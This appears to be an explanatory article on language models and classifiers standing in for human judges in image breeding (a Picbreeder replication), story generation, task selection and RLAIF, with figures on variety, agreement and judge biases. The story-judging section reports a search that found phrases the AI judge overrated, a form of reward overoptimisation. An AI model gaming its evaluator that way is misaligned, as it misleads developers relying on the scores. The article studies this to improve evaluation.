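| Random choices throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

With default settings, the model came close to people on semantic recall, but its selections were barely more varied than random ones. They did make images more recognisable, as instructed. Tree balance is harder to interpret because random branching scores highest and people score in the middle.

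### Near-duplicates, favourites and noise

Many of the archives contain dozens of versions of the same fox or fishbone. The models also kept branching from the same few images and seldom started from scratch, which is why tree balance is low. They did so even when random picks gave them a more varied archive to branch from.

Earle and colleagues also compare two lines of descent that each ended in a car. The line chosen by people went from a face to an eye, a frog and then the car. The line chosen by the model went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a bonnet ornament and then the car. These are selected examples, but the model's smaller steps match what the researchers generally saw in the models' archives.

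Other models did worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite drifted towards fine-grained noise, and two smaller Qwen models produced almost nothing else. But larger or newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro, which is newer than the default, scored lower on semantic recall and filled archives with mushroom-like shapes.

### Random picks, memory and personas

The researchers tried three ways of making the models' choices more like those of a crowd.

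The first was to replace some selections with random ones. When 25% were random, both kinds of coverage rose and semantic recall held steady, though the images looked less refined. When every selection was random but the model still decided which images to branch from and how to rate them, semantic recall was 0.082, compared with 0.080 when those decisions were random too. Each figure has a standard error of 0.001, so this is weak evidence that branching and rating alone can guide the search.

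The second was the model's memory of earlier steps. A model that saw only the current batch often published duplicates, and its visual coverage was 0.527, compared with 0.614 under the default setting, which also showed it the previous step. More memory did not help further. With ten previous steps, semantic recall fell to 0.079 and several archives filled with detailed pictures of soda cans seen from above. Variety recovered when the model could see its whole session, but in those runs it was also instructed to explain how its image differed from the most similar one in the archive, and that instruction may have caused the recovery.

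For the third, a language model wrote 1,000 short personas, and each session used one at random. One persona was looking for the yellow of a lemon rind, and another behaved like a plumber checking for leaks. Using only ten personas did not increase variety, apparently because each kept returning to its own part of the archive. One, looking for the red of terracotta, published many nearly identical red squares. With 100 or 1,000 personas, variety rose considerably.

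Earle and colleagues suggest that having many personas forces each one to work with other personas' images. This is plausible, because in an archive of 2,000 images, each of ten personas has published about 200, and a random sample of 100 images will include about ten of its own. With 1,000 personas, each has published about two images, and only about a tenth of samples will include at least one of them. The researchers have not tested this explanation.

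### Did the personas match people?

With 1,000 personas, semantic coverage was 0.734 (standard error 0.013), about the same as the human archive's 0.730. But this measure may overstate the variety of the models' images. Between 10% and 20% of the images in the 1,000-persona archives were uninterpretable, mostly grey patterns, which hardly appear under other settings, and these contributed heavily to semantic coverage. If the captioning model describes one patch of noise as a feather and another as a cathedral, the measure counts them as two different subjects.

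Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had already shown in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) that image classifiers can be highly confident about pictures that people can't recognise. Earle and colleagues propose captioning each pattern several times to see whether the description changes. Removing the patterns and recalculating the coverage would also help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro both selected the images and wrote the captions, so it could have made the same mistakes in both steps. The human archive also comes from a single run, and a second human run might have differed from the first by more than the gap between people and models.

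The researchers think the human archive is more varied and evocative, but they knew where the images came from. Nobody has asked people to judge the two kinds of archive without telling them which is which. The researchers suggest such a study as future work. It would cost little compared with the roughly $150,000 they spent on model fees for the experiment.

### A classifier as the judge

An earlier system, the Innovation Engine, used an image classifier in place of Picbreeder's users. The program bred CPPN images and kept one champion for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories that the classifier had been trained to recognize in photographs. Each champion was the image with the classifier's highest confidence score for that category. A mutant of one champion could replace the champion of any category in which it scored higher, so an image bred as one object could become the ancestor of an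 image of another. Lehman, Risi and Clune report in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* that the images won an award at a university art show.

An extension of the method produces virtual solid objects. The program renders each object from six angles and multiplies the classifier's six confidences, so an object has to look right from every angle to score well. Six values of 0.9 give 0.53, but five of 0.99 and one of 0.1 give less than 0.10. In the better of two long runs, 18.2% of categories reached an average confidence above 0.85. The program made little progress on some categories, including particular breeds of dog.

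The champions also show what the classifier responds to. Some contain several bananas or matchsticks, because extra copies raised its confidence. Letting the background colour evolve also helped, perhaps because most fish in the training images were in water, so the classifier associates fish with a blue background.

Lehman and colleagues asked 23 people 20 questions, each of which had them rank three objects by how closely they resembled a category. The classifier had high confidence in one object, had moderate confidence in another, and had assigned the third to a different category. People as a group never preferred the third object. This shows that they could usually see the intended resemblance, but the questions covered only categories in which evolution had succeeded. The study found no significant difference between the high-confidence and moderate-confidence objects, so it gives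 little support for pushing confidence as high as possible.

The researchers acknowledge that the system's criteria for what is interesting never change. Its 1,000 categories are fixed, whereas a Picbreeder user could pursue an image that fitted none of them.

### Judging stories

Language models made it possible to describe in words what counts as good. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that breeds short texts. A language model writes a variation on texts already in the collection. A language model then judges the new text by answering a yes-or-no question about its quality, and the program calculates a score from the probabilities of the two answers. The judge also places the text on a scale, such as from romance to horror, and the program keeps the best text in each section of the scale.

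Co-authors and colleagues then read a selection of texts without knowing which method had produced them. On texts from the full method, their labels for genre, ending or sentiment matched the judge's 83% of the time and each other's 80% of the time. Averaged over all five methods in the study, the figures were 74% and 73%. The judge therefore agreed with people on the kind of text roughly as often as they agreed with each other. These figures do not show whether it agreed with them about which text was better.

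The evidence on quality is less encouraging. One of the other methods kept only the texts that the judge scored highest, whatever their type, and readers rated these 3.53 on average. The full method's texts averaged 3.90, and texts written from a fixed prompt with no search averaged 4.13. The judge's quality scores mostly followed readers' ratings, but the relationship weakened for scores between 0.995 and 1. The researchers suspect that the search had found phrases the judge scored too highly. This is the same problem as overoptimisation of a reward model, although nobody had trained this judge on comparisons of these texts.

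In another experiment, GPT-4 wrote poems and scored them. Its scores for the same poem varied by no more than one point out of ten, which is good repeatability but does not show whether readers would agree with the scores.

The person running the search still has to name the kinds of variety that matter. When the researchers asked for stories that varied in whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted.

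### Judging which tasks are interesting

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to choose what a reinforcement-learning agent should practise. An agent in a large environment can waste its time on endless small variations of one skill. The program first favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, then asks the language model which tasks are interesting and multiplies the chance of practising the boring ones by 0.001.

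In Crafter, a two-dimensional game about gathering materials and making tools, agents trained this way learned 82 tasks, compared with 55 when the program considered only their progress and four when it picked tasks at random. This is good evidence that the filter helps, but weaker evidence that the model can identify what people find interesting, because the researchers defined the boring tasks themselves, mainly as repetitions such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one. Recognising these is much easier than judging whether a strange new image is worth pursuing.

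The successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), uses a model to invent tasks and write the code for them. A model then compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is different enough to be interesting. A check like this might have caught many of the duplicate foxes in the Picbreeder experiment.

### AI feedback in reward learning

*Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) uses a model's judgements in place of some or all of the human ones in RLHF.

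1. A developer writes instructions for the judge, for example to prefer the more accurate answer.
2. The judge, a language model, receives the instructions, a request and two answers, A and B. The software records *q*, the probability that the judge gives to A being better.
3. A learning algorithm fits the reward model's scores *s* to these probabilities, and the rest of the training is the same as in RLHF.

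The loss for each pair in step 3 is

loss = −*q* · ln σ(*s*_A − *s*_B) − (1 − *q*) · ln σ(*s*_B − *s*_A)

If *q* is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with A as the winner. If *q* is 0.75, the loss is lowest when A scores higher by ln 3, or 1.10, the same gap as when 75% of people prefer A. A single AI judgement can therefore indicate how close a comparison is, which would take many human votes. But *q* is the judge's confidence, which may not equal the share of people who would choose A. In the story experiments, the judge's probabilities did not change evenly with the meaning of the text, so the researchers had to adjust the sections of their scale.

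Models can give other kinds of feedback too. According to *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bai and colleagues' *Constitutional AI* (2022) used critiques and revisions written by a language model to improve a model's helpfulness and harmlessness. More recently, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 judged its own answers by comparing them in pairs.

Model judges can have biases. One is *position bias*, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 70% of the time. This bias adds ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, to the first answer's advantage in log-odds. If answer A's true advantage is 0.5, the judge prefers it 79% of the time when it comes first and 41% when it comes second. A developer can ask in both orders and average the two measured advantages, 1.35 and −0.35. This recovers the true 0.5 if the bias is equally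 strong in both orders.

Swapping the order of the answers does not reduce a bias towards long ones, because their lengths stay the same. Developers can adjust for this bias with a length term like the one Chatbot Arena uses for human votes.

A judge may also favour text in its own style, and this bias is hard to separate from a preference for quality when the judge and the policy are the same model. A judge from another company may help, but models trained on similar text can share preferences. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* suggests combining several judges in the hope that they make different mistakes. As with ensembles of reward models, this does not correct the mistakes they share.

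### What human choosers contribute

The Picbreeder experiment suggests that differences between people mattered a great deal. A run with default settings resembles a site with a single user who completes 2,000 sessions, forgets each one afterwards, and so cannot get bored with a subject such as foxes. Real users arrived with different interests, and some presumably moved on when the site already had plenty of what they liked. Personas restored some of this variety, but the resulting archives contained many patterns that nobody could identify, whereas the original site had both variety and recognisable images.

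People's choices may also have shaped the networks behind the images. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite happened to breed a skull, and Earle and colleagues examined its network the same way Kumar and colleagues had examined the network of a skull bred by people. Changing one weight at a time usually left the skull recognisable, unlike in the network trained by gradient descent. But no single weight opened the mouth or closed an eye, whereas some weights in the human-bred network did. NEAT grew both bred networks from small ones, so gradual growth may explain what they have in common, and human choices may explain the weights that control single features. This is a guess, because it rests on one skull of each kind and the model's skull was cruder.

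In reward learning, people provide a standard that does not depend on the AI judge. A developer who can collect only a few hundred human judgements should have people check some ordinary answers and some that the judge scores highest. The ordinary answers show how well the judge agrees with people in general. The highest-scoring ones need a separate check because training pushes a policy toward the top of the scale, where agreement was weakest in the story experiments.
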